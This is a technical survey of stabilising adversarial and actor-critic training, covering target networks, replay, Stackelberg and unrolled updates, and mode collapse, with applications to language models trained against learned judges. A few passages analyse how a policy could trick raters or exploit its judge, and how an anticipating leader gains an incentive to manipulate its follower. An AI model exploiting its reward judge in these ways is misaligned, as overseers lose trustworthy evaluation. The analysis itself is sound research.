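The target network, the lagged copy that supplies the next state's value, keeps a critic's target from moving with every update. DDPG and TD3 update the copy's parameters w̄ a little at a time:

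w̄ ← τw + (1 − τ)w̄

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this Polyak averaging, although it is an exponential moving average that gives recent parameters the most weight. With TD3's value of τ = 0.005, the copy moves halfway to a fixed w in about 138 updates. This takes about 277 critic updates because TD3 updates the copy only every second step.

The lag matters because small errors add up over time. If the critic's estimate falls short of its target by 0.1 in every state, and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimated return is too low by 10. Fujimoto and colleagues compared fast and slow target networks on Hopper, first with a fixed policy and then with one that was still learning. With the fixed policy, the estimates fluctuated more without a lag but settled at similar values. With the learning policy, the estimates diverged widely when the targets moved fast. The worst instability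 therefore came from the interaction between actor and critic, even though only the critic's targets lag.

A target network can slow the spread of an error without removing its cause. Suppose a critic estimates the values of two successive states as w and 2w, and trains only on the transition from the first to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state is 1.98w. If a frozen copy of the critic supplies the target, the critic learns a w that is 1.98 times the copy's, so w nearly doubles each time the copy is refreshed.

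### Averaged judges

Pfau and Vinyals considered target networks inapplicable to GANs because a discriminator's labels don't depend on its own estimates. But a lagged copy of the discriminator, such as an averaged one, can score the generator's outputs while the current discriminator trains on ordinary labels. In TD3, by contrast, the actor follows the current critic, and lagged networks are used only to compute the critic's targets.

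The Dirac-GAN shows the cost. Let the generator follow a copy m of the discriminator's slope, which approaches the current slope at rate ρ:

θ′ = −m, ψ′ = θ and m′ = ρ(ψ − m)

The eigenvalues satisfy λ³ + ρλ² + ρ = 0. For any ρ > 0, two of them have positive real parts, so the parameters spiral outwards. With ρ = 1, each turn of the spiral takes them about six times further from the equilibrium. This happens because the lagged copy keeps pushing the generator in the old direction after the discriminator has begun to change direction.

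Averaging the judge reduces the damping. With a gradient penalty of strength γ, training converges if γ(γ + ρ) is above 1. Training therefore converges at any lag when the penalty is 1, but a penalty of 0.5 requires ρ to be above 1.5.

In return, averaging reduces noise. If each judge update added independent noise to otherwise steady weights, averaging with τ = 0.005 would reduce that noise to about 5% of its original size. Real judges' errors last longer than one update, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging helps most when the judge's scores fluctuate quickly around a slow trend, and least when the problem is the slow circling.

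Historical averaging penalizes both models for moving far from the average of their past parameters. In the Dirac-GAN, the average of a circling path lies near the centre, so the penalty pulls both models inwards and damps the circling. The generator still follows the current discriminator.

### Memory of past outputs

A replay buffer stores earlier outputs so that the evaluator can train on them again. TD3's buffer holds every transition from the run. Pfau and Vinyals point out that only the critic can use a replay buffer. The actor can't reuse old critic gradients, because they apply to its past actions, not its current ones.

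Replay has been compared to fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Similarly, a discriminator with a replay buffer learns to recognize samples from a mixture of past generators. This could keep the generator from returning to an earlier kind of output that the discriminator would otherwise no longer detect.

Replay distorts a discriminator in a way that it doesn't distort a critic. The reward for a stored action remains correct after the policy changes. A stored image is still correctly labeled "generated", but it may no longer be typical of what the generator produces. This matters because the discriminator's scores depend on how often each kind of image appears among the generated examples.

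Suppose again that 80% of real images are A and the rest are B. An earlier generator produced A half the time, and the current one has reached the correct 80%. If the discriminator trains equally on both generators' outputs, 65% of the generated images it sees are A, and the optimal scores are 0.55 for A and 0.36 for B. These scores push a correct generator towards producing too much A. If the buffer keeps every output, the scores become equal when the average of all past generators matches the data, even if the current one doesn't.

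Fictitious play has the same limitation. In finite zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour converges, but their latest moves may keep changing. This may explain why Pfau and Vinyals couldn't get correct samples from a GAN with a replay buffer, although they didn't give a cause. Discarding old samples from the buffer reduces the distortion, but the discriminator also forgets the generator's earlier fakes sooner.

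### The same devices in language-model training

All of these devices reappear in recent systems that train a language model against a co-trained judge. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Its only reward is the judge's estimated probability that an answer came from a reference set. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies a similar score by a verifiable reward. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a judge to score reasoning token by token.

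| | Bou and colleagues | Damani and colleagues | Fanconi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trains alone first | None reported | 20 steps | 250 steps |
| Judge updates per policy update | One, unless skipped | One, unless skipped | Three |
| Judge skips updates when accuracy is above | 75% or 90%, depending on the task | 80% | No such rule |
| Stored outputs | Last 500 batches (one task only) | Half recent, half from the whole run | Last 50 batches |
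| Copy that gives rewards | Averaged (same task only) | Current judge | Current judge |

A warm-up, in which the judge is first trained alone, keeps the policy from learning from an untrained judge's nearly random scores. Fanconi and colleagues use a warm-up that is long compared with the 400 joint steps that follow. They update the judge three times for each policy update. They argue that with a single update the judge lags behind the policy, which makes the rewards noisy and easier to exploit.

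Bou et al. and Damani et al. instead limit the judge with an accuracy gate. Bou et al. measure the judge's accuracy on each new batch before training on it and keep a running average. After an initial period, the judge skips the update if the average is above a threshold. It must update after 20 or 50 skips in a row, depending on the task, so that it stays current with the policy.

Bou and colleagues used replay and averaging only in their largest experiment, where a language model wrote abstracts for grant proposals. Stored outputs and their paired references made up a third of each judge batch, but the gate's accuracy measure excluded them. The averaged copy of the judge used a τ of 0.005, as in TD3. If the gate skips updates, the copy applies the missed averaging steps at the next update, so after a gap of 50 steps it moves 22% of the way to the current judge.

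During this experiment, the judge's accuracy on current outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored outputs stayed high. This suggests that the judge could still detect old tricks, as intended, but the two models kept adapting to each other's changes. Bou and colleagues didn't test the gate, the buffer and the averaged copy separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering also reduced instability without eliminating it.

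### Near its optimum, but not too strong

The two-timescale argument favours a judge that stays close to its best response, while an accuracy gate deliberately holds it back. Whether this is a real conflict depends on how different the policy's outputs are from the reference. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the highest accuracy any judge can reach is

1/2 + TV/2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A 75% threshold corresponds to a TV of 0.5. Above that, the gate can stop the judge short of its optimum. Below it, even a perfect judge can't stay above the threshold unless it has memorized the references, so the gate has little effect and the judge can train fully.

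The gate therefore holds the judge back mainly when the two distributions are far apart, and lets it approach its best response near the equilibrium, where local convergence theory applies. Training on long texts may never reach that stage, because each sentence gives the judge another chance to detect a difference, so TV may stay high throughout.

Holding the judge back early in training makes sense if an optimal judge gives a poor training signal. A nearly perfect judge might score a group of answers at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. VARL subtracts the group's average score but doesn't rescale the differences, so these scores give a gradient 100 times smaller than 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would. Reinforced Adversarial Learning also divides by the group's standard deviation, so both sets of scores give the same gradient. The policy therefore gets a full-sized update even if the tiny differences are mostly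 noise.

The judge in Fanconi and colleagues' system is less exposed to this risk because its labels depend partly on correctness. A policy's response counts as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and the negative examples include expert reasoning with deliberate errors. More training can therefore help the judge rank good and bad reasoning, not just recognize the policy's style. This makes three updates per step easier to justify than for a judge that learns only who wrote the answer.

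Developers can also change the optimum itself for a judge of that kind. Damani and colleagues train their discriminator only on model outputs that pass the verifiable check, so it can't reach high accuracy by recognizing obvious failures. In their story-writing task, they give it short descriptions because a judge that read the full stories relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's responses then oscillated. An accuracy gate can't detect this reliance on length, since a judge can reach 80% accuracy whether it measures length or assesses the writing.

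## Training one player to anticipate the other

A fast evaluator stays close to its best response, but the policy's gradient still treats the evaluator as fixed. Developers can instead train the policy on a gradient that includes the evaluator's likely response to the update. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, anticipating how a follower will respond.

### Stackelberg and Nash equilibria

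At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's choice is its best response to the leader's, and the leader can't do better with any other choice, given how the follower would respond to it.

The game −θ²/4 + θψ − ψ²/2, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises, shows the difference. As described earlier, training settles at θ = ψ = 0, which isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the generator leads, however, the discriminator responds to every θ with ψ = θ, and the generator's loss becomes θ²/4, which is lowest at θ = 0. The point is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the discriminator leads instead, the game has no equilibrium, because for any fixed ψ the generator can lower its loss without limit by increasing θ.

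Leading can be an advantage. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts a textbook result that the leader's return at a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as at any Nash equilibrium if the follower always has exactly one best response. This is because the leader could always play its part of the Nash equilibrium that is best for it, and the follower's only best response would be to play the other part.

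### The total derivative

Suppose the leader has parameters θ and loss f, and the follower has parameters w and loss g. At the follower's best response w*(θ), its gradient ∂g/∂w is zero. The gradient must remain zero when θ changes, so

∂²g/∂θ∂w + (∂²g/∂w²) dw*/dθ = 0

If ∂²g/∂w² is positive, the implicit function theorem guarantees that w* varies smoothly with θ near this point. Solving for dw*/dθ and applying the chain rule to f gives the leader's total derivative:

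df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ − (∂²g/∂θ∂w) (∂²g/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which treats the follower as fixed. In the second term, ∂²g/∂θ∂w measures how much the leader's move changes the follower's gradient. Dividing by the curvature ∂²g/∂w² gives the distance the follower must move to bring its gradient back to zero, which is shorter when the curvature is greater. The factor ∂f/∂w measures how much that movement changes the leader's loss. With many parameters, the second derivatives become matrices, and ∂²g/∂w² is called the follower's Hessian.

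The Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty has the objective L = ψθ − γψ²/2. The generator's ordinary gradient is ψ. The discriminator's loss is −L, so its curvature is γ and its best response is θ/γ. The total derivative is

ψ + (1/γ)(θ − γψ) = θ/γ

The ψ terms cancel, so the generator moves towards 0 at a rate that doesn't depend on the discriminator's current slope. The discriminator still responds to the generator, but the parameters can't circle because that would require influence in both directions. The eigenvalues, calculated here for equal learning rates, are −γ and −1/γ.

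| Penalty γ | Ordinary gradient | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 1.00i | −0.1 and −10 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.97i | −0.5 and −2 |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | −1 (twice) |
| 10 | −0.10 and −9.90 | −0.1 and −10 |

Anticipation helps most when the penalty is weak. With γ = 10 there is no rotation to remove, and the two methods behave almost identically. With γ = 0 the total derivative doesn't exist, because its formula divides by the discriminator's curvature, which is 0.

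How much anticipation matters also depends on ∂f/∂w. In a zero-sum game, f = −g, so ∂f/∂w is zero whenever the follower is at its best response. The correction then vanishes, so timescale separation can replace it and takes less computation. In a general-sum game such as actor-critic learning, ∂f/∂w need not be zero at the follower's best response, and the correction can remain large even if the critic is fully trained.

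### Unrolled GANs

Finding a neural discriminator's best response for every generator update requires too much computation. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) approximate it by calculating K future gradient steps from the current discriminator. They score the generator's samples with the resulting discriminator and backpropagate through all K steps to update the generator. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. With K = 0, this is standard GAN training, and as K grows, the predicted discriminator approaches a locally optimal one.

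The generator's gradient again has two terms. The first is the ordinary gradient against the forecast discriminator, and the second accounts for how that forecast changes with θ. Metz and colleagues argue that leaving out the second term encourages mode collapse. Without it, each update is a small step towards producing only the highest-scoring sample. With it, the gradient includes the discriminator's response of lowering the score wherever the generator concentrates its samples.

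The penalized Dirac-GAN shows how much the second term adds. Suppose K forecast steps leave a fraction r of the gap between ψ and its best response. The gradient is then rψ + (1 − r)θ/γ with the first term alone, and r²ψ + (1 − r²)θ/γ with both. If each of five steps removes 10% of the remaining gap, the weight on the outdated ψ is 0.59 with the first term alone and 0.35 with both. Ten steps with the first term alone also give 0.35, so backpropagation has the same effect as doubling K in this game.

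Metz and colleagues found the same ratio in an experiment with eight clusters of points. They made the discriminator lag by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update. Training then needed five unrolling steps to converge with both terms and ten with only the first. The exact match may be a coincidence, because neural networks don't follow the quadratic formula. When the discriminator kept up, both versions needed three steps, which fits the rule that the correction vanishes near the best response.

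Unrolling also works without a penalty, where the exact total derivative doesn't exist. With K forecast steps of size η, the generator's gradient in the plain Dirac-GAN is ψ + 2Kηθ. The 2Kηθ term damps the rotation, which disappears when Kη reaches 1.

To measure variety, Metz and colleagues built images from three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, and deliberately used small networks. The table shows the average number of combinations that appeared in 25,600 samples.

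| Unrolling steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Discriminator half the generator's size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Larger networks produced all 1,000 combinations even without unrolling. Unrolling by a single step sometimes gave worse results, as it did for the larger discriminator here. It also made the distribution of colours in generated digits less like the real one, perhaps because it caused oscillation.

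On CIFAR-10, unrolling made no obvious difference to image quality. But in a search of each generator's inputs for the closest match to a training image, the version with 10 unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of images, and the standard GAN for less than 1%. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to K, the number of unrolling steps. A generator that drew digits one column at a time needed more unrolling than the simpler models and was trained with 20 unrolling steps.

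Averaging past models differs from anticipating the other player's response. Despite its name, the optimizer Lookahead takes several ordinary steps and then moves the original parameters part of the way towards the result, without calculating how the other player would respond. Metz and colleagues tested a related idea by training a generator against an ensemble of past discriminators. Using the most recent ones didn't visibly improve stability, and spacing them further apart made training diverge. They suggest that the generator exploited errors in old discriminators that training no longer corrected. The averaged discriminator in the Dirac-GAN had a similar problem.

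### Stackelberg actor-critic

Zheng and colleagues use the exact formula instead of a forecast. In their one-step example, where the reward is −θ²/5 and the critic predicts wθ, a fully trained critic has w = −θ/5. An actor that follows w moves in the right direction, but w is only half the true slope of −2θ/5, and training the critic faster can't fix this.

The total derivative accounts for the critic's response. After the critic has responded, its prediction for the current action equals the reward, so the derivative of that prediction is the reward's true slope. Before the critic has caught up, the formula gives the actor an update of −w − 3θ/5. The −3θ/5 term moves the action directly towards 0, and the circling disappeared in the simulation.

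Zheng and colleagues built Stackelberg versions of a basic actor-critic method, DDPG and soft actor-critic. The actor leads in the basic method because the critic is meant to evaluate the current policy. They tested the other two both with the actor as leader and with the critic as leader.

All three versions need the inverse of the follower's Hessian, which can be unreliable for a neural network because some directions have almost no curvature. They therefore add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

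(∂²g/∂w² + λI)⁻¹

The update approaches the total derivative as λ approaches 0 and the ordinary gradient as λ grows. The experiments used λ = 0 on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and λ = 500 on the continuous-control tasks. How much anticipation remains at λ = 500 depends on the critic's curvature. Because of the inverse, each leader update takes about as much computation as 15 ordinary gradients, but training takes only about twice as long because most of the time is spent simulating the tasks.

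They also prove local convergence to a Stackelberg equilibrium, under these conditions:

- Training starts close enough to the equilibrium.
- The equilibrium is stable under the Stackelberg updates, with strictly positive curvature in the follower's loss.
- The actor's total derivative is bounded, and both update directions vary smoothly enough with the parameters.
- The step sizes and the gradient noise meet conditions like those in Borkar's theorem, with the actor as the slow model.

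Their one-step example doesn't meet these conditions, because the critic's curvature is 2θ², which is 0 at the equilibrium. The practical algorithms also depart from the conditions. The total derivative is a product of several averages, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate it from samples heuristically.

In their experiments, actor-led versions matched or beat the standard algorithms on every task. On CartPole, the Stackelberg method with one critic step per actor step outperformed the basic method with 80 critic steps. The correction therefore did more than compensate for a slow critic, as the example with the wrong slope would suggest. Taking several critic steps improved the Stackelberg method further, because the critic's response is then closer to the one the formula assumes.

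DDPG improved clearly on every task when the actor led. Soft actor-critic improved much less. It rewards the actor for keeping its actions random. When Zheng and colleagues added such a reward to the one-step example, the ordinary and Stackelberg updates behaved similarly. The actor was a better leader than the critic in all their experiments. They attribute this to the critic's squared-error loss, which usually gives the critic a well-defined best response, whereas the actor's loss is closer to linear.

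### The gap between actor-critic and the policy gradient

Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, identify what the actor's ordinary update leaves out. They compare the critic's prediction for an action with its one-step target, which gives the residual

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where γ is the discount factor again. A positive residual means that the critic's estimate was lower than its target. Summed along a whole episode with the usual discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus the first prediction. It follows that

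true return = predicted return + average residual

where the average covers the states and actions that the policy visits, and both returns are multiplied by 1 − γ. An actor that maximizes the critic's prediction follows the gradient of the first term and ignores the second.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the average residual is −θ²/5 − wθ, and its derivative with respect to θ is −2θ/5 − w. Adding this to the ordinary gradient, w, gives the true slope, −2θ/5, for every w, even if the critic is untrained.

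Many algorithms already include part of this correction because they average the actor's gradient over all the states the policy visits. The remaining part accounts for how the policy affects which residuals occur. The correction moves the actor towards actions with positive residuals and away from those with negative residuals, whose values the critic has overestimated relative to its target. Without it, the actor's update does not directly discourage actions that the critic overestimates.

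Wen and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg total derivative equals the true policy gradient when the critic stores a separate value for each state and action and trains on the current policy's data. The result holds whatever values the critic currently stores. An actor that anticipates the critic in this setting is therefore maximizing the real return.

The correction is difficult to estimate from samples. The total derivative should include how θ changes the data that the critic trains on, but a stored batch of samples can't be differentiated with respect to θ. In a small maze with a critic trained on stored samples, the Stackelberg method performed about as well as a basic actor-critic method.

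Wen and colleagues got better results by training a second critic to predict the sum of future residuals. This method learned faster than the others in the maze, and faster than soft actor-critic on all three continuous-control tasks they tried, although they had to clip the residuals to keep training stable. A Stackelberg version of soft actor-critic was not clearly better than the original. Giving soft actor-critic 10 critic updates per actor update, instead of one, consistently improved it.

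### Who should lead when a policy faces a learned judge

If the policy leads, it trains on the score it would receive after the judge has retrained. Whether this rewards better responses depends on how the judge learns.

Suppose people rate a random sample of the policy's responses, and the judge learns to predict the ratings by least squares with a constant term. The judge's average prediction on that sample then equals the average rating, so the policy's average score after retraining is its average rating. The policy gains nothing from a response the judge overrates, because retraining would remove the error. To raise its score, it has to produce responses that people rate more highly, although it could still learn to trick the raters.

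The result changes if the rated responses aren't representative. Suppose people rate only coding responses, which make up 10% of the total, and the judge gives every response the average of those ratings. If coding responses are rated 1 and all others deserve 0, the policy receives an average score of 1, although the true average is 0.1. The total derivative gives improvements in coding ten times the weight that coding's share of the prompts warrants, and gives improvements elsewhere no weight. All of this gradient comes from the policy's influence on the judge, because a judge that scores every response equally provides no direct gradient.

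Some experimental evidence suggests that leaders can learn to manipulate a follower. In *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used the total derivative to train one of two simulated fencing robots. Two of the best attackers learned to lure the defender into postures that limited its movement. They did this within a match, not by influencing how the defender trained, so the result bears only indirectly on judges.

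The follower's objective also matters. Huang and colleagues study a robot controller that leads against an adversary controlling the environment. They warn that an adversary that only lowers the controller's return may create impossible environments, so the controller learns little or becomes too cautious. They therefore also reward the adversary for environments in which another controller could do well. A judge that only searched for reasons to give low scores could similarly make a language model too cautious. ATAC, an offline reinforcement-learning method, uses a pessimistic critic as the follower but also requires it to fit recorded data.

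The opposite order makes the judge the leader. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes RLHF this way. The policy is trained to be optimal for the current reward model, and the reward model is adjusted to predict people's preferences between that policy's outputs. The reward model therefore has to be accurate on the responses its scores will encourage. An ordinary reward model is trained before the policy changes, so its accuracy on those responses isn't guaranteed.

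This order requires the policy's best response to vary smoothly with the scores. Without a penalty, the best response is to give only the highest-scoring answer, so it changes abruptly when a different answer takes the top score. The KL penalty used in RLHF prevents this. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the penalty weight is 1. Changing the score gap from −0.1 to 0.1 then raises an answer's probability from 47.5% to 52.5%. Without the penalty, it would jump from 0% to 100%.

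A leading judge can also steer the policy. Suppose people always agree about one kind of response but split 60 to 40 on another. Even a perfect judge has an average prediction loss of about 0.67 on the second kind, compared with 0 on the first. A judge that anticipates the policy can lower its loss by steering the policy away from responses that people disagree about, whether or not those responses are better. Any leader that anticipates its follower has an incentive to influence it, and whether that influence is useful depends only on the leader's objective.

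### Stackelberg games between language models

Other recent formulations keep the judge frozen and let two policies play against each other. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), a leader writes a response, and a follower sees it and tries to write one that a learned preference model prefers. Because the preference model compares two responses directly, it can represent cyclic preferences, which a reward model can't because it gives each response a single score.

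For example, suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A Stackelberg leader chooses A because it wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, more than B or C would against theirs, and the follower then chooses C. At a Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities of 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Pásztor and colleagues argue that such randomness is undesirable when users need consistent answers.

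They tested the method on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The follower consistently outperformed models trained with RLHF or with a Nash version of the game, while the leader performed about as well as the Nash model. The follower also improved responses from other models without further training. The follower's advantage comes partly from seeing a draft first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anticipation on the leader.

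In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a similar game to find a judge's mistakes. They train an ensemble of preference models and measure how much the models' predictions vary. The leader writes a response that should cause little disagreement among the models, and the follower writes an alternative that should cause as much as possible. Developers can then ask people to label the resulting pairs and retrain the judge on them.

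Small experiments used a synthetic judge instead of people. Compared with the reference policies, the trained policies produced more response pairs on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and preferred the wrong response. The method can't detect errors that all the models share. If three models predict preferences of 90%, 60% and 30%, the variance is 0.06, but if all three wrongly predict 80%, it is 0.

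Both methods give the follower a faster learning rate instead of computing the total derivative. This is a reasonable substitute here because the two policies' objectives are opposed, apart from the penalties that keep each policy close to its reference model. Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the unique equilibrium when both penalties are positive and every response has its own adjustable probability. A neural language model doesn't meet the second condition, so they train it with a policy-gradient version that the proof doesn't cover.

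## Mode collapse and loss of variety

Mode collapse occurs when a trained model produces only a few of the many kinds of output in its target distribution. Each kind is a mode, such as one digit in a dataset of handwritten digits. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, partial collapse is common, but complete collapse, where every input gives the same output, is rare. In partial collapse, a generator may keep reusing the same colours and textures, or show one dog from several angles.

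"Mode collapse" refers to two different problems. A GAN's equilibrium is as varied as the data, so a collapsed generator has failed to reach it. A policy that maximizes a fixed score does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so its collapse may mean that training has succeeded. A better optimizer can help a GAN reach its equilibrium, but it only makes the policy collapse sooner.

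### Two modes, with and without retraining

Suppose half of the real data are A and half are B, and a generator produces 80% A. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.385, and B at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.714. The generator therefore learns to produce more B. If the discriminator keeps training, B's score falls as B becomes more common, and both scores reach 0.5 when the generator produces equal shares of A and B. If the discriminator is frozen, B keeps its higher score.

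The table uses a simplified update, which adds the difference between the two log scores to the generator's log-odds of B.

| Updates | Share of A, discriminator always optimal | Share of A, discriminator frozen at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 60% | 54% |
| 3 | 55% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 50% | below 0.01% |

The frozen scores were correct for the original generator, and the first update is the same in both columns. If the gap between two modes' scores stays fixed, the generator eventually loses the lower-scoring mode, however small the gap is.

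### Hopping between modes

Retraining the discriminator doesn't guarantee variety either. If the updates in this example are ten times as large, A's share goes from 80% to 0.8%, then to 99.7%, then to 0.7%. After each update, the generator produces almost only one mode, even though the discriminator is optimal at every step. The shares can settle at 50% only if the updates are less than four times as large as those in the table.

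In Metz and colleagues' eight-cluster experiment, the standard GAN similarly hopped between clusters and never gave significant probability to more than one at a time. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) describes a small game with three real points on a circle. When the generator's outputs all gather near one point, the best discriminator always moves to one of the other two.

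*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains why the outputs move together. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so its gradient can push many similar samples towards one point that it currently rates as realistic. Once the samples are identical, they all receive the same gradient, so the discriminator can move them away from that point but can't separate them.

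The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* relates collapse to the order of the minimum and maximum in the GAN objective. If the generator chooses first and the discriminator responds, the generator's only optimal choice in the two-mode example is to produce A half the time. If the discriminator chooses first, its best choice is to score both modes at 0.5. Every generator then does equally well, including one that produces only A. The objective V equals −log 4 in both orders, but only the first order requires variety. The tutorial observes that gradient updates often behave as if the discriminator chose first, a tendency that unrolling counteracts.

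Researchers have also blamed the loss function. The review *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) argues that the non-saturating loss promotes collapse because it is related to reverse KL divergence, KL(p_G ‖ p_data), which a generator can keep fairly low while ignoring some modes. Forward KL, KL(p_data ‖ p_G), heavily penalizes missing modes. The tutorial argues against this explanation because GANs that approximate forward KL also collapse. In addition, both divergences are zero only when the two distributions match, so reverse KL favours dropping modes only if the generator can't reproduce all of the data.

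### Measuring variety in GANs

Mode collapse can be hard to spot by looking at samples. Metz and colleagues note that dropping rare modes generally makes samples look better, because the remaining samples are more typical. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore estimated variety by looking for duplicates. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a sample of about √N images will probably contain a duplicate. They used software to find the most similar pairs and then checked them by eye.

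When DCGAN was trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 generated faces had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests the model could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. Its training set had over 200,000 images. The closest training images looked different from the duplicates, so the generator hadn't simply memorized the data. Another model, ALI, needed about 1,000 samples to reach the same chance of a duplicate, which suggests around a million distinct faces. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 500 samples for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars.

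The variety of DCGAN's images also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This fits earlier theory showing that a small discriminator may not be able to tell a diverse dataset from a much smaller set of generated images. The objective can then be close to its optimum despite the lack of variety, so better optimization alone might not help. Arora and Zhang call their experiment on discriminator size a crude first test.

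### Judging samples in batches

Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, lets the discriminator compare samples within a batch. For each sample, the discriminator computes several vectors of learned features. The closeness of samples i and j on vector b is

c_b(i, j) = exp(−‖M_{i,b} − M_{j,b}‖₁)

where M_{i,b} is that vector for sample i and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The discriminator adds up each sample's closeness to the others and uses the totals as extra inputs. In a batch of 64 identical images, each total is 63. If all the distances are 5, it is only 0.42. Real and generated samples go into separate batches, so the discriminator can learn how much variety the real data have.

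People distinguished digits generated with this method from real ones 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, though this result measures realism rather than variety. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) uses a simpler version of the method that gives the discriminator a single value based on the standard deviations of features across the batch.

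*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) joins several samples into one input, which the discriminator classifies as a whole. The paper proves that this penalizes generators with strong mode collapse. For example, suppose the data have ten equally common kinds of image. One generator omits two kinds and produces the other eight equally often, while a second produces five kinds 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. The best discriminator for single images is right 60% of the time against either generator. The best discriminator for pairs is right 68% of the time against the first and 62% against the second. In an experiment on data with 25 clusters, a GAN whose discriminator classified pairs produced samples from all 25.

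However, *ComGAN* (2023) shows that an optimal discriminator for joined samples adds up the raw scores it would give them separately. A repeated image is therefore no extra evidence if the discriminator already accounts for how often the generator produces each image. Repetition is more useful when the discriminator hasn't yet adapted to the generator's current output. In the two-mode example, ten randomly drawn real samples are all of one kind only 0.2% of the time. A discriminator that judges ten samples at once can reject batches that are all A or all B, so the generator gains nothing by switching between them.

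### Entropy bonuses and divergence penalties

Reinforcement learning usually protects variety by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, or a KL penalty to the policy's objective. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model (usually the policy's starting point), R(y) is the score of output y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An entropy bonus leads to the same formula with a uniform distribution in place of π_ref.

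*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that these penalties prevent mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make collapse optimal. The formula on their project page (2026) is the one above, and dividing its values for two outputs gives

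π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

A difference in scores therefore changes the probabilities exponentially. The table shows this for a reference model that produces 80% A and 20% B.

| Objective | Optimal share of A if scores are equal | Optimal share of A if B scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | any share | 0% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 50% | 27% |
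| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 80% | 0.02% |

In the last row, A keeps a nonzero probability but appears about once in 5,500 outputs, so the guarantee of nonzero probability doesn't ensure variety in a sample of practical size.

Another limitation of the KL penalty is that, at any strength, it preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for answers with equal scores. Equal scores are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a rare way of solving a problem correctly stays rare relative to a common one. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same criticism of training with verifiable rewards.

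*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak KL penalty can also favour narrowing when the network cannot represent the ideal policy. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. A varied one is correct 99.0% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, while a narrow one is correct 99.5% of the time and has a divergence of 5. If the penalty has weight β, their objectives are 0.990 − β and 0.995 − 5β, so the narrow policy scores higher when β is below 0.00125.

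GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching to forward KL doesn't reliably preserve variety when the divergence is a penalty added to a reward, because a forward-KL penalty has its own optimal policy, which can also be concentrated. The expectation that it would help comes from the usual account, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which reverse KL can concentrate on one mode and forward KL tends to cover them all.

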